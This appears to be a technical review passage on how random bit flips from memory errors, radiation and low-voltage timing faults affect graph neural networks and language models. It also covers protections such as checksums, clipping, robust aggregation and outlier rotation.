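The injection tool PyGFI flips each bit of the stored numbers independently with a fixed probability, the bit error rate. Wang and colleagues tested every power of ten from 10^−9 to 10^−2 and averaged the accuracy over ten runs at each rate. Most networks kept their accuracy up to a rate of about 10^−6 and lost it quickly at higher rates. Wang and colleagues note that many convolutional networks have similar cutoff rates. SGC on Pubmed showed no noticeable loss even at 10^−4.

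One suggested reason the networks differ is that SGC has the fewest weights and so takes the fewest flips. This is easy to test by comparing the expected number of flips in each network when its accuracy starts to fall, which is its number of weights times 32 bits (PyTorch's default) times the error rate at that point.

| Network and dataset | Weights | Error rate where accuracy starts to fall | Expected flips at that rate |
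|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 23,000 | 10^−6 | 0.7 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 59,000 | 10^−6 | 1.9 |
| GCN, Pubmed | 8,000 | 10^−5 | 2.6 |
| GAT, Pubmed | 33,000 | 10^−6 | 1.1 |
| Chebyshev, Pubmed | 16,000 | 10^−6 | 0.5 |
| SGC, Cora | 10,000 | above 10^−5 | over 3.2 |
| SGC, Citeseer | 22,000 | above 10^−5 | over 7.0 |
| SGC, Pubmed | 1,500 | above 10^−4 | over 4.8 |

On Pubmed, SGC tolerates an error rate at least 100 times as high as the Chebyshev network does, but only about ten times as many flips. The experiment tested error rates a factor of ten apart, so it can hardly resolve a tenfold difference. Much of the apparent difference between the models therefore comes from their size. SGC may still tolerate slightly more flips, because it took more than three on average on every dataset without a noticeable loss, while the others began to fail at between half a flip and three.

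The cutoff rates are also rough because so few flips matter. Only one flip in 32 hits the top exponent bit, which does the most damage to weights below 1. For GCN on Cora, ten runs contain about 0.2 such flips at a flip rate of 10^−6 and about 2 at 10^−5, so the average accuracy depends on whether one or two of the ten runs happen to contain one.

Some flips produce "not a number" (NaN), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. Wang and colleagues found that NaN in a weight did more damage than any other error. A single flip can produce NaN only from a number with an absolute value between 1 and 2, because the top exponent bit is the only 0 in that number's exponent. GCN's weights run from about −1.8 to 1.9, so a few are at risk. GAT's weights all lie between −0.93 and 0.92, so no single flip can turn a stored weight into NaN, though one can still create a number so large that later sums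 overflow.

Wang and colleagues call their fault model multi-bit because they had seen single instructions at Meta produce several wrong bits. But at the error rates where accuracy starts to fall, the fault model almost always flips a single bit in each corrupted number. With independent flips at a rate of 10^−6, only about one in 65,000 corrupted numbers has two flipped bits. In the GPU simulations of *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, by contrast, faults often changed several bits, and some turned results into NaN, infinity or zero. PyGFI's cutoff rates are therefore best read as results for scattered memory errors.

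### What size leaves unexplained

Two networks of the same size can differ in how easily a bit flip disrupts them. *On the Relationship Between Robustness and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (Kummer, Gansterer and Kriege, 2025) studies how many flips it takes before a network can no longer distinguish certain nodes. A network must compute different numbers for two nodes to put them in different categories.

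Suppose two nodes have aggregated features (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the next layer computes one output with the weights 0.5 and 0.25. The outputs are 0.5 and 0.75. If a flip in the second-highest exponent bit shrinks the weight 0.25 to about 10^−20, both outputs become 0.5. Later layers then cannot separate the nodes unless another output still distinguishes them. Flips that shrink a weight usually do little harm, but this one removes the only difference between the nodes.

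Kummer and colleagues derive bounds on the number of flips needed to destroy a graph network's ability to tell nodes apart, and test the main predictions on ten datasets. Networks with ReLU were particularly vulnerable when linked nodes tend to be alike and the input features have few dimensions or only mark a node's type. ReLU adds to the problem because it turns all negative inputs into zero. The theory is mainly about attacks, and they cite evidence that random flips seldom destroy this ability. Deliberately chosen flips can do far more harm than random ones. *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) reports that an extremely small number can reduce a low-precision graph network to practically random output. However, in *Bit-Flip Fault Attack*, Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao (2025) found a large gap only for GAT on Cora, where accuracy was 51% with chosen flips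 and 74% with random ones. In five other tests the gap was about one percentage point.

### Layers, weights and activations

Wang and colleagues found that, in all three two-layer networks, bit flips in the first layer's weights reduced accuracy at error rates orders of magnitude lower than flips in the second layer's did. They attribute the difference to the layers' positions and numbers of weights.

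The difference between the layers in PyGFI's results may come mostly from their numbers of weights. A GCN for Cora turns 1,433 input features into 16 hidden ones and then into 7 category scores. Its first layer has 1,433 × 16 = 22,928 weights and its second has 16 × 7 = 112, for a total close to the 23,000 that PyGFI lists. At the same error rate, the first layer therefore takes about 205 times as many flips. The ratio is 167 for Pubmed and 617 for Citeseer. Finding out which layer is more fragile per flip would require putting the same number of flips into each, which PyGFI's sweeps do not do.

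Weights were more sensitive than activations even though most of these networks have fewer weights than activations, so the number of values can't explain the difference. On Pubmed, GCN computes 16 hidden features and 3 scores for each of 19,717 documents, or about 375,000 activations, compared with 8,000 weights. At an error rate of 10^−6, a run has on average 12 flips in activations and 0.26 in weights.

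The activation flips do less harm because each one affects only a document and its neighbours. Pubmed's documents have 4.5 neighbours on average, so a wrong hidden value can spoil about 5.5 documents in the next layer. Even if all 12 flips ruined every document they could reach, only about 66 of the 19,717 would be wrong, or 0.3%. Zou and Wu (2025), in *Ralts*, tested GCN, GAT and GIN and also found that errors in weights were worse than errors in the nodes' values. When they corrupted only the weights or only the nodes' values, accuracy held up to an error rate between 10^−7 and 10^−6.

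### Errors inside a graph layer

PyGFI changes numbers in memory, so Wang and colleagues use activation errors to represent faults in MAC units, whose results are stored as activations. This is a reasonable approximation for a wrong final sum, but it misses part of how such errors spread. Recent accelerators usually compute HW first and then multiply by Â, so an error in HW reaches neighbouring nodes within the same layer. An error in the layer's stored output occurs after the multiplication by Â, so it spreads one link less.

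Most of the work in a graph convolutional network happens before the neighbours' values are combined. Peltekis and Dimitrakopoulos (2024) found in *GCN-ABFT* that computing HW, the product of the node features and the weights, took more than 90% of the running time for Pubmed and 95% for Nell, a larger graph. A fault at a random moment would therefore probably strike before the step that can spread the error to other nodes.

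Peltekis and Dimitrakopoulos flipped one random bit per run in the result of a float32 multiplication or addition, 5,000 times for each of four datasets. They report far more damage than PyGFI's results would suggest. Between 92.6% and 96.9% of the flips changed the category of at least one node, and the average flip affected from 28% of the nodes on Pubmed to 69% on Cora.

These figures are hard to reconcile with how a graph convolution works. In a two-layer network, one wrong result can affect only the nodes within two links, perhaps a few dozen documents in Cora. Most bit flips in a float32 number barely change its value, so they shouldn't change any node's predicted category. The experiment may have corrupted more than one result per run, or the count may include nodes whose scores changed but whose category did not. The figures are therefore weak evidence that graph networks are fragile.

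The experiment is more useful as a test of checksums. An ordinary checksum (ABFT) would check the two products of a graph layer separately. Peltekis and Dimitrakopoulos check them together, using the fact that the sum of all the entries of ÂHW equals

s H w

where s holds the column sums of Â and w holds the row sums of W. Both can be computed in advance if the graph and weights don't change.

In the five-node graph, B's column in Â adds up to 0.5 + 0.354 = 0.854. If an arithmetic fault makes B's entry in HW too large by 8, the layer's output is too high by 4.0 at B and 2.8 at A. The output sum is then too high by 8 × 0.854 = 6.8, while the predicted sum is still correct, so the two no longer match. A column of zeros in Â would hide such an error, but Kipf and Welling's self-links prevent one.

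The combined check needed 12% to 29% fewer operations than two separate checks, which saved 1.3% to 3.7% of the layer's total work. With an alarm threshold of 10^−7, it detected all the injected arithmetic errors. In 2% to 3% of runs, the flip hit the checksum itself and raised a false alarm. Peltekis and Dimitrakopoulos left out faults in the circuits that look up the nonzero entries of a sparse matrix. Such a fault can fetch the wrong number, which the checksum can't detect.

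### Clipping to the neighbours' range

Wang and colleagues also tested three ways to protect the networks from errors in weights. Two use circuits that detect which bit is wrong, much like the Razor flip-flops in low-voltage arrays, and then set either that bit or the whole number to zero. The third clips each weight to the range it has in a fault-free network, which needs no new hardware. All three worked about equally well, and GAT kept acceptable accuracy up to an error rate of 10^−3, compared with 10^−6 without protection.

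This fault tolerance can save energy by allowing the memory to run at a lower voltage. Wang and colleagues estimate that, for weights stored in a 22-nanometre on-chip memory, accepting an error rate of 10^−6 would save 42.1% of the energy, and setting faulty bits to zero would raise the saving to 59.1%.

One filter for activations clips each feature of a node to the range between the lowest and highest values of that feature among the node's neighbours. It skips nodes with only one neighbour. For example, a node has the values [3, 6, −2] and its three neighbours have [4, 4, −1], [2, 4, −2] and [2, 3, −3]. The neighbours' ranges are 2 to 4, 3 to 4 and −3 to −1, so the filter changes the node's values to [3, 4, −2].

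The filter clips correct values outside the neighbours' range as well as corrupted ones, so it makes nodes more like their neighbours even in a fault-free run. A corrupted value in a neighbour widens the range, so the filter can miss errors in the same feature of two neighbouring nodes. With the filter, GAT kept its original accuracy at an error rate of 10^−5, about 100 times the rate it tolerated without protection. Clipping to a fixed range and resetting the faulty bit did about as well for GAT. Setting the whole number to zero was worse than no protection, probably because it discards a mostly correct value after a harmless flip.

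Fixed-range clipping had almost no effect on SGC. The only activations in that network are the logarithms of the category probabilities, which directly determine the answer. If a flip makes one of them huge and positive, clipping lowers it to the highest value seen in fault-free runs, which is still likely to exceed the values for the other categories.

### Robust aggregation

Zou and Wu build the protection into the step that combines the neighbours' values. They propose three replacements for the usual average.

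- Distribution-based aggregation records the mean and standard deviation of each feature during training. At inference, it leaves out values that are too many standard deviations from the mean.
- Dynamic weighting keeps every neighbour but multiplies its values by 1/(d² + 1), where d is the neighbour's distance from a central point that the network learns in training.
- Cosine aggregation compares the direction of a node's feature vector with that of each neighbour and ignores links between nodes that are too dissimilar.

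With dynamic weighting, a large error M in one feature moves the neighbour about M away from the centre. The neighbour's weight is then about 1/M², so the error adds only about 1/M to the weighted sum, and larger errors do less damage. The disadvantage is that the neighbour's other features, which may be correct, also lose their influence.

Cosine aggregation is meant for errors in the graph itself. If a flip creates a link between two unrelated documents, their features will probably differ, so the method can ignore the link. It cannot restore a link that a flip has deleted.

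Zou and Wu tested these methods on eight datasets, with 50 runs per setting. An error rate of 3 × 10^−5 flips about 22 bits in the weights of a GCN for Cora. For errors in weights or node values, the distribution-based and weighted methods improved node classification accuracy by an average of 44.1% over plain averaging and 43.7% over a neighbour-based clipping method like PyGFI's. For errors in the graph, cosine aggregation improved accuracy by 16.3% and 10.6% over the same two methods.

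Judging by the first pair of figures, neighbour-based clipping was hardly better than no protection, although PyGFI's results for it were good. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Zou and Wu's error rate is three times the one at which GAT still kept its original accuracy with the filter. Their average also includes errors in weights, which comparing neighbours is poorly suited to catch. A wrong weight shifts the same feature in many nodes at once, so a node's wrong value looks normal next to its neighbours' wrong values. Distribution-based aggregation compares values with statistics from training, which the fault does not affect.

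Both approaches rely on linked nodes being alike, because this similarity makes a corrupted value stand out. In Kummer and colleagues' analysis, the same similarity makes a network easier to damage, since the nodes start out closer together.

Zou and Wu found that pruning, which sets some weights to zero, did not reliably make graph networks more robust, and they suspect that the irregular structure of graphs is the reason. A simpler explanation may be that pruning removes too few of the dangerous flips. Pruned weights are fairly safe, because flipping the top exponent bit of a zero gives 2.0, which is about as large as GCN's biggest fault-free weights. But pruning 60% of the weights, the most Zou and Wu tried, reduces the number of dangerous flips only by a factor of 2.5, which is a small change when error rates range over several powers of ten.

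Larger graphs could tolerate only lower error rates in Zou and Wu's tests. They attribute this to the larger amount of data exposed to flips, but that can't be the whole reason when the errors are in node values. At the same error rate, a graph with ten times as many nodes takes ten times as many flips, so the share of damaged nodes should stay about the same. The number of links per node probably matters more. Their largest dataset, a graph of products with 2.4 million nodes, has about 25 links per node, compared with 2 in Cora, so each error reaches many more neighbours.

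The new methods are also faster than taking the median of the neighbours' values, an older way to resist outliers. The median took 6.22 times as long as the plain average because it has to sort the values. Distribution-based aggregation took 1.42 times as long as the plain average, dynamic weighting 1.08 times and cosine aggregation 1.37 times. On the two largest graphs, the new methods took between 1.7 and 2.1 times as long.

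### A graph network in a particle detector

Changing numbers in software can make a network's answer wrong, but it can't make the chip hang. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues, 2026) studies such hangs in the trigger at Belle II, a particle physics experiment. The experiment produces too much data to store, so the trigger decides within 4.4 microseconds which collisions to keep. Part of the trigger runs a graph network on a reconfigurable chip to group signals from the detector that measures particle energies. The chip sits close to the collisions, where radiation can flip its bits.

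Sotiropoulos and colleagues simulated the whole design signal by signal and injected 1,442,840 bit flips across its 211,245 signals. They counted three kinds of failure: a stage that stopped making progress, a run that took too long, and output that the next system couldn't read. They fed the design random data and did not check whether the network's answers were right.

The experiments injected one flip every 1.846 microseconds on average, several orders of magnitude above the real rate. Only 0.02% of the runs where flips could hit any part of the design finished cleanly, so the results are useful for comparing parts of the design but not for predicting how often it would fail. The table shows the results when each part received flips at this rate. The last column is the average time to failure divided by 1.846 microseconds.

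| Part of the design | Share of signals | Average time to failure | Flips before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 22.7% | 30.3 µs | 16 |
| Graph network | 55.0% | 46.8 µs | 25 |
| Postprocessing | 2.8% | 59.5 µs | 32 |
| Output link | 19.4% | 108.8 µs | 59 |

Preprocessing failed after fewer bit flips than the graph network, even though the graph network is the largest part. The output link is probably less robust than it looks, because the monitors that detect a stalled stage sit in front of it and its failures show up late.

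The existing test setup watched for stalls only inside the graph network and otherwise checked the final output. With that setup, preprocessing appeared to run for 142.0 microseconds before failing, nearly five times as long as with monitors between the stages. A stall can also appear outside the stage where the fault occurred. In 33% of the runs with flips only in postprocessing, the monitors first detected a stop in the graph network's output, because the blocked postprocessing stage could not accept more data.

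Running three copies of the design and taking a majority vote would catch many of these faults, but the copies would not fit on one chip, and spreading them over several would take too long. Sotiropoulos and colleagues instead plan to protect the graph network and preprocessing first. They also suggest building the monitors into the chip, where they could run beside the network without slowing it down, and resetting the design whenever a stage stalls.

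## Timing errors in language models

At low voltage, the high bits of a sum settle last. Most of the evidence on how this affects language models comes from one group at Peking University. Its 2025 study, *ReaLM*, injected errors into text models, and *CREATE* applied the method to models that control robots and game characters. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) summarises the ReaLM results and the group's other work.

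### Flipping bits in 32-bit sums

ReaLM tested OPT-1.3B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, three open models from Meta with 1.3 to 8 billion weights. The tasks were predicting Wikipedia text, predicting the last word of a passage, picking the most sensible ending for a short description, summarising news articles and solving school maths problems.

ReaLM tests language models that multiply 8-bit integers. The chip adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator and converts the sum back to 8 bits for the next step. ReaLM flips random bits in the 32-bit sums at a chosen bit error rate (BER), in some tests at a single high bit position, instead of simulating late signals. It then compares the model's accuracy or perplexity with that of a fault-free run.

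Xie and colleagues report in their study of ageing chips that the bit error rate a model can tolerate ranges from 10^−7 to 10^−3, depending on which matrix product the errors occur in. A product that computes 4,096 features for each of 1,024 tokens produces about 4.2 million sums, or 134 million bits. A rate of 10^−7 flips about 13 of those bits, while a rate of 10^−3 corrupts about 3% of the sums.

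Flips in the low bits do little damage. The damage grows with the bit position and then levels off, because the conversion to 8 bits caps the result. If the conversion divides by 256, a sum of 3,000 becomes 12. Flipping bit 14 of the sum gives 76 instead, and flipping any bit from 15 to 30 gives the maximum of 127, even though bit 15 adds only 32,768 to the sum and bit 30 adds about a billion.

Errors had similar effects in most of a model's layers, with the early layers somewhat more vulnerable.

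### Which matrix products are fragile

A Llama block contains nine kinds of matrix product. Six belong to attention: Q, K, V, the scores QKᵀ, the weighted average SV (where S holds the scores after softmax) and the output projection O. The other three, called Up, Gate and Down, belong to the feed-forward stage. Up and Gate each widen a token's row, the stage multiplies the two results number by number, and Down narrows the row again.

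ReaLM found that the products O and Down were much more sensitive than the others. In the ageing study, the chip raises its voltage only when errors would reduce accuracy too much. The table gives that study's comparison for Llama-3-8B on the last-word task, including the result when the chip runs each product under its own limit.

| Product | Voltage after ten years | Average power saved |
|---|---|---|
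| No errors allowed | 1.02 V | none |
| Q, V, QKᵀ, SV, Gate or Up | 0.90 V | 17.0% |
| K | 0.94 V | 14.3% |
| Down | 0.99 V | 7.8% |
| O | 1.01 V | 3.1% |

Six of the nine matrix products never needed a higher voltage, but O needed nearly as high a voltage as a chip that allows no errors. O and Down do about 35% of the multiplications by weights in Llama-3-8B, so running them at a safe voltage loses much of the possible saving.

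Unlike the rest, O and Down send their outputs straight into the residual path and then into normalisation, where one very large number shrinks all the token's other features, as in a vision transformer. An error in V first has to pass through an 8-bit conversion, a weighted average and the output projection. The ranking also agrees with the stuck-bit experiments on Swin-T, where faults in the output projection's weights did the most harm of all faults in the blocks.

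This doesn't explain why K needed more voltage than Q. One plausible reason is that a wrong key affects many tokens' scores, while a wrong query affects only one token's.

Errors also did more harm in the prefill stage, when the model reads the prompt, than in the decode stage, when it generates the answer. The KV cache passes errors from prefill on to every new token. Prefill may also involve more arithmetic. The planning model in *CREATE* typically reads 740 tokens and writes 25, so at a fixed error rate about 30 times as many flips occur in prefill. O and Down were the most sensitive products in both stages.

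### A few large errors or many small ones

ReaLM also held the total error in a matrix product fixed and varied how many sums shared it. In the tolerant products, a few large errors or many small ones did little harm, while a moderate number of medium-sized errors did the most. In the sensitive products, even a few large errors severely reduced performance.

The conversion to 8 bits can explain the pattern in the products that tolerate errors. The table spreads a total error of 1,048,576 over different numbers of sums, again dividing each error by 256 and capping it at 127, and assumes that the correct results are near zero. The sum of the squared errors is a rough measure of the damage.

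| Errors in the 32-bit sums | After conversion to 8 bits | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 error of 1,048,576 | 1 value off by 127 | 16,129 |
| 32 errors of 32,768 | 32 values off by 127 | 516,128 |
| 1,024 errors of 1,024 | 1,024 values off by 4 | 16,384 |
| 1,048,576 errors of 1 | about 4,096 values off by 1 | about 4,096 |

The cap removes most of the single huge error, and rounding removes most of the tiny ones. The errors in the second row are just large enough to reach the cap, so it barely reduces them. In O and Down, one capped value may still be far larger than the token's other features, and normalisation then spreads the error to those features.

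### Checking a product with sums

A checksum can detect such errors without repeating the computation. Suppose a weight matrix W has the rows (2, −1), (0, 3) and (1, 2), and the activations of three tokens are the columns (4, 2), (1, 5) and (3, 1). Each token gets three results, one for each row of W. The column sums of W are 3 and 4, so the predicted sum of the second token's results is 3 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 23.

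Suppose late signals flip bit 4 in one result for the first token, bit 9 in one result for the second, and bit 4 in one result for the third.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 6, 6, 8 | −3, 15, 11 | 5, 3, 5 |
| Results with errors | 22, 6, 8 | −3, 527, 11 | 5, 3, 21 |
| Actual sum | 36 | 535 | 29 |
| Predicted sum | 20 | 23 | 13 |
| Mismatch | 16 | 512 | 16 |

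A mismatch shows which token has an error but not which of its results is wrong, so the usual remedy is to recompute the product. Two errors of opposite sign in one token's results can cancel and go undetected.

The check requires little computation. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the chip computes the column sums once in advance. For each token, it then needs 4,096 multiply-adds for the predicted sum and 4,096 additions for the actual sum, compared with 16.8 million multiply-adds for the product. ReaLM adds a column of MAC units to the array for the predicted sums and a row of adders for the actual sums. Together with the circuit that evaluates the mismatches, these units increase area by 1.42% and power by 1.79%.

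Most of the overhead comes from recomputing. At a bit error rate (BER) of 10^−7, a matrix product with 4.2 million sums contains 13 flips on average, so a strict check would trigger recomputation of almost every such product, including many whose errors would not have affected the answer.

### Correcting only the harmful errors

ReaLM's statistical version recomputes a product depending on the size and frequency of its errors. The designers choose how much loss to accept, either a rise of 0.3 in perplexity or a fall of 0.5% in accuracy, and use injection experiments to find which combinations of size and frequency exceed that limit. The chip repeats a product only when its mismatches fall within this set of combinations, called the "critical region".

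In the example above, the total mismatch is 544 and all three tokens have an error. The same total could come from 34 mismatches of 16. A strict check treats both cases alike, but the statistical check can recompute one and accept the other. For O and Down, the region has to include cases with only a few large errors.

The method cut the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29, just under the permitted 0.3, so the second figure partly reflects the limit that the designers chose. The overview by Li and colleagues reports energy savings over earlier protection methods of 23% for K in OPT-1.3B, at 0.72 volts, and 24% for V in Llama-3-8B, at 0.70 volts. Neither K nor V is among the most sensitive products, and the savings for O and Down are probably smaller.

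The critical region depends on the measure used to fit it as well as on the model. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy can look stable under bit flips while the generated text becomes noticeably worse. A region fitted to a 0.5% fall in accuracy could therefore allow errors that a reader would notice.

The check is easier with integer arithmetic because there is no rounding. For bfloat16, *Calibrating the Checksum* measured the rounding errors and set the tolerance just high enough to avoid false alarms. The check then caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest mantissa bits.

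Checksums of this kind cover one matrix product at a time and can't check the softmax between QKᵀ and SV. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes a single check for the whole attention calculation, including softmax, that adds 5.3% to hardware area and less than 1.9% to energy use.

### Planners and controllers in CREATE

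*CREATE* studies robot systems that combine two models. A language model, the planner, breaks a goal into subtasks, and a much smaller controller chooses each movement. The main test system, JARVIS-1, plays the computer game Minecraft. Its planner has 7.9 billion weights and its controller has 61 million. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, the planner lists steps such as chopping wood, and the controller carries out each one over hundreds of actions.

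The researchers used timing analysis to find the error rate of each accumulator bit at each voltage in a 22-nanometre array with 8-bit multipliers, 24-bit accumulators and a normal supply of 0.9 volts. To compare the models, they flipped each of the 24 bits with the same probability. To estimate energy savings, they used the simulated error rate for each bit.

The main measure for an agent is the share of attempts in which it completes its task within 12,000 steps. Classification accuracy doesn't apply because several different actions may be acceptable at any moment. The second measure is the average number of steps in successful attempts. Extra steps also take energy, so an agent that wanders because of arithmetic errors can use more energy at low voltage than it would have at normal voltage.

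The step count leaves out failed attempts, so it understates the delay when the hardest attempts fail. The researchers repeated each test at least 100 times and report an uncertainty of 3% to 5%, which seems too low. With 100 attempts, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points at a success rate of 90% and about 10 points at 50%.

The planner's success rate collapsed near a bit error rate of 2 × 10^−8, while the controller's fell noticeably only around 10^−4, a rate 5,000 times as high. Size explains part of the gap, because one planner call uses about 52 times as many multiply-adds as one controller step and so has many more bit flips at the same error rate. But a controller that runs for 2,000 steps does far more arithmetic in total than one planner call, and it still tolerates a higher error rate.

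Tolerance also depends on how the system uses the two models. The planner usually runs once per task, so one bad plan can misdirect hundreds of actions. A bad action from the controller affects only one step, because the next step starts from a new image. Tolerance varied with the task too. Chopping wood and mining stone, which need an exact sequence of actions, failed abruptly above 10^−4, while finding chickens and collecting wool got worse gradually.

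In the planner, O and Down were again more fragile than K. In the controller, the products differed only slightly. The researchers trace this to outliers, a few activations much larger than the rest even in a fault-free language model. The range of valid results has to be wide enough to include these outliers, so large errors can also fall within it. In one example, an error changed the mean used in the planner's normalisation from 5.36 to 9.93. An error in the controller, which has no such outliers, changed the standard deviation only from 7.05 to 7.21.

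### Removing outliers to make errors visible

*CREATE* protects both models by replacing any result outside the valid range with zero. Zero is usually closer to the correct value than the cap is, because most results are small. If the correct value is 12 and an error pushes it past 127, capping it at 127 leaves it off by 115, while zeroing it leaves it off by 12. At a BER of 10^−5, zeroing raised the planner's success rate from 0% to 85% for a wooden pickaxe and from 0% to 83% for a stone one.

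Errors inside the valid range remain, so the researchers also shrink that range by spreading the outliers over all the features. They multiply the weights of O and Down by a Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have the same size, and undo the rotation in the weights of the next step. For four features the matrix is

½ × [(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1)]

The rotation turns the values (100, 2, −2, 4) into (52, 46, 50, 52). The vector's length stays the same, so the normalisation divides by the same number, but the largest value is about half as big. With 4,096 features, a single outlier shrinks to 1/64 of its size. The chip can then treat much smaller results as errors. The rotation adds no computation at run time because the weights already contain it.

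With both protections, the planner succeeded in 85.6% of attempts at a BER of 10^−2, compared with 90.4% at 10^−6. At the higher rate, about a fifth of 24-bit sums contain a flipped bit.

A small extra network predicts from the current image whether many actions are about equally good, as when the agent is looking for a tree. If so, the system lowers the controller's supply voltage, and it raises the voltage again when one particular action matters. Averaged over the eight Minecraft tasks, the three techniques together cut computing energy by 40.6% without lowering the success rate. They cut the energy use of the whole chip, including memory, by about 30% to 37%, depending on the model.

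The tests also included ThUnderVolt's method, which skips the product that follows a late one. This method had worked well on convolutional networks, but in these tests it skipped so many operations at low voltage that task success fell. Checksums were no longer worthwhile below 0.85 volts because they caused constant recomputation.

### Whether random flips represent late signals

*CREATE* checked its simple error model, which flips every bit at the same rate, by repeating the wooden-pickaxe test with the simulated rate for each bit. The success rates differed slightly but followed the same trend. This is unsurprising, because if all real errors fell in the top 7 of 24 bits, as they did in Maras and colleagues' simulation of identical transistors, the simple model would put 29% of its flips there. It would then understate the rate of large errors by a factor of about 3.4, which is a small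 shift on a scale running from 10^−8 to 10^−2.

However, both versions flip bits independently at random, and the comparison does not test this assumption, which is the one most likely to be wrong. Real timing errors depend on the operands and recur in the same slow MAC units. In a weight-stationary array with 128 columns, one slow unit would corrupt the same 32 of a layer's 4,096 features for every token, while random flips at the same average rate would scatter over all the features. Maras and colleagues saw one slow unit ruin ResNet-50, but neither ReaLM nor CREATE injects such errors into a language model.

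Recurring errors would also make recomputing, the usual remedy for a checksum mismatch, less effective. If the chip repeats a product with the same numbers, units and voltage, many of the same signals will be late again. Recomputing would help reliably only at a higher voltage, with a slower clock or on different units.

Zhang and colleagues found in *READ* that timing errors are linked to sign changes. A sum that stays near zero changes sign more often than one that grows steadily, so outliers may have fewer errors than small results do. Random bit flips don't reproduce this difference, but *READ* itself uses them to estimate accuracy, with a different rate for each layer.

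O and Down are fragile because of their position in the block, so random high-bit flips are a reasonable way to compare one matrix product with another. The flips are a weaker basis for choosing a supply voltage, and they may exaggerate the typical error from defective hardware. *Calibrating the Checksum* cites tests by Ma and colleagues in which checksums missed the silent errors on 14 of 15 faulty production machines, apparently because those errors were too small to distinguish from rounding.

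### From small models to large ones

The products O and Down were the most vulnerable to errors in ReaLM's tests, in the later test on Llama-3-8B and in the JARVIS-1 planner. But these models all have between 1 and 8 billion weights. *CREATE* lists but excludes robot planners with more than 50 billion weights, because they run on cloud servers and injecting errors would be too expensive or impossible.

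The 61-million-weight controller has neither the outliers nor the fragile products, which shows that extrapolating from very small models can mislead. Outliers have been widely reported in language models with billions of weights, so larger models probably share the weakness in O and Down.

The tolerable error rate is less likely to carry over to larger models, because more bits flip in a larger model at the same bit error rate (BER). Wider layers make normalisation less sensitive to one wrong value, but only in proportion to the square root of the width. A model with four times the width and twice the depth has about eight times as many flips per token, but each error can be only about twice as large before it distorts the token.

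## Single bit flips during a language model's answer

A run in the low-voltage experiments could contain anywhere from zero to hundreds of bit flips, which makes it hard to tell how a single flip affects an answer. Huang and colleagues instead flipped one bit per run. Their injection tool, LLMFI, can place the flip in any layer and at any point while the model reads the question or writes the answer.

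Huang and colleagues tested three open models: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini with 3.8 billion weights, a DeepSeek chat model with 6.9 billion, and Google's Gemma-7B with 8.5 billion. All three computed in float16. Nine of the 13 tasks consist of multiple-choice or yes/no questions, two of maths problems and two of programming exercises. They ran every question ten times per setting, each time flipping one bit at a random place in a random block. The flip hit either an activation (a computation fault) or a weight (a memory fault).

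### How one error reaches later tokens

A language model generates text autoregressively, meaning that each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called the prefill, and scores every token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Huang and colleagues always picked the highest-scoring token, so a fault-free run gives the same answer every time.

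An error can affect later tokens through the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. Even if a wrong entry does not change the current token, it may distort the weighted average of values at every later step.

A wrong token does more obvious harm, because it becomes part of the input for later tokens. Sun and colleagues, who ran a similar study before LLMFI, describe a maths problem in which a fault changed a "+" to a "−" in the second step of the working, and the mistake carried through to the final answer.

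LLMFI divides a run into three stages. In the prefill stage, the model processes the prompt and the program keeps only the cache. In the first-token stage, the model processes the last prompt token again, using the cache, and chooses the first token of the answer. The decode stage covers all later tokens. The table shows Phi's accuracy, in percent, on four of the tasks after a single bit flip in an activation or a weight.

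| Task | Fault-free | Prefill, activation | Prefill, weight | First token, activation | First token, weight | Decode, activation | Decode, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 85.20 | 84.08 | 83.82 | 81.76 | 84.34 | 85.03 | 85.20 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 84.00 | 82.71 | 81.67 | 79.35 | 83.11 | 84.00 | 84.00 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 83.03 | 82.92 | 80.72 | 82.90 | 80.22 | 82.91 | 82.54 |
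| HumanEval (code) | 54.27 | 52.44 | 50.61 | 50.00 | 49.39 | 53.82 | 53.42 |

In the multiple-choice tasks, the first token is the answer, so a fault in the later decode stage cannot change it. The worst case is a bit flip in an activation at the first token. On BoolQ, this lowers accuracy by 4.65 percentage points, or about one extra wrong answer in every 22 runs.

A flipped weight does less harm while the model generates its answer than during the prefill. Flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655, but the error also depends on the activation that the weight multiplies, and during generation the weight acts only on the one token being processed rather than on every token of the prompt.

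Weight flips do more harm than activation flips when the model writes out a solution. A flipped weight causes errors at every step, while an activation flip may have little effect after the step in which it occurs. On GSM8K, activation flips lower Phi's score by about 0.1 points at any stage, while weight flips in the first two stages lower it by 2.3 and 2.8 points.

These figures give the damage per fault, but real faults would hit the prefill far more often than the first-token pass, because the prefill does about 500 times as much arithmetic for a 500-token prompt. On BoolQ, a prefill flip does less than a third as much damage as a first-token flip, but the difference in frequency outweighs this, so most of the expected damage comes from the prefill. This agrees with the ReaLM results at a fixed error rate.

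Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *FT2* that faults during the generation of the first token have little effect on the answer. They tested Meta's OPT-6.7B on questions about short texts. Faults during the first token led to wrong answers in at most 0.41% of runs, as long as the program replaced any "not a number" (NaN) with zero. Without protection, faults at any time made 2.62% to 8.56% of answers wrong, depending on the type of flip.

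The two results are compatible. In *FT2*, generating the first token includes reading the whole prompt, so most flips during that step hit a prompt token of little importance. The first word of a written answer is also often "the", whereas the first word in a yes/no task decides the result.

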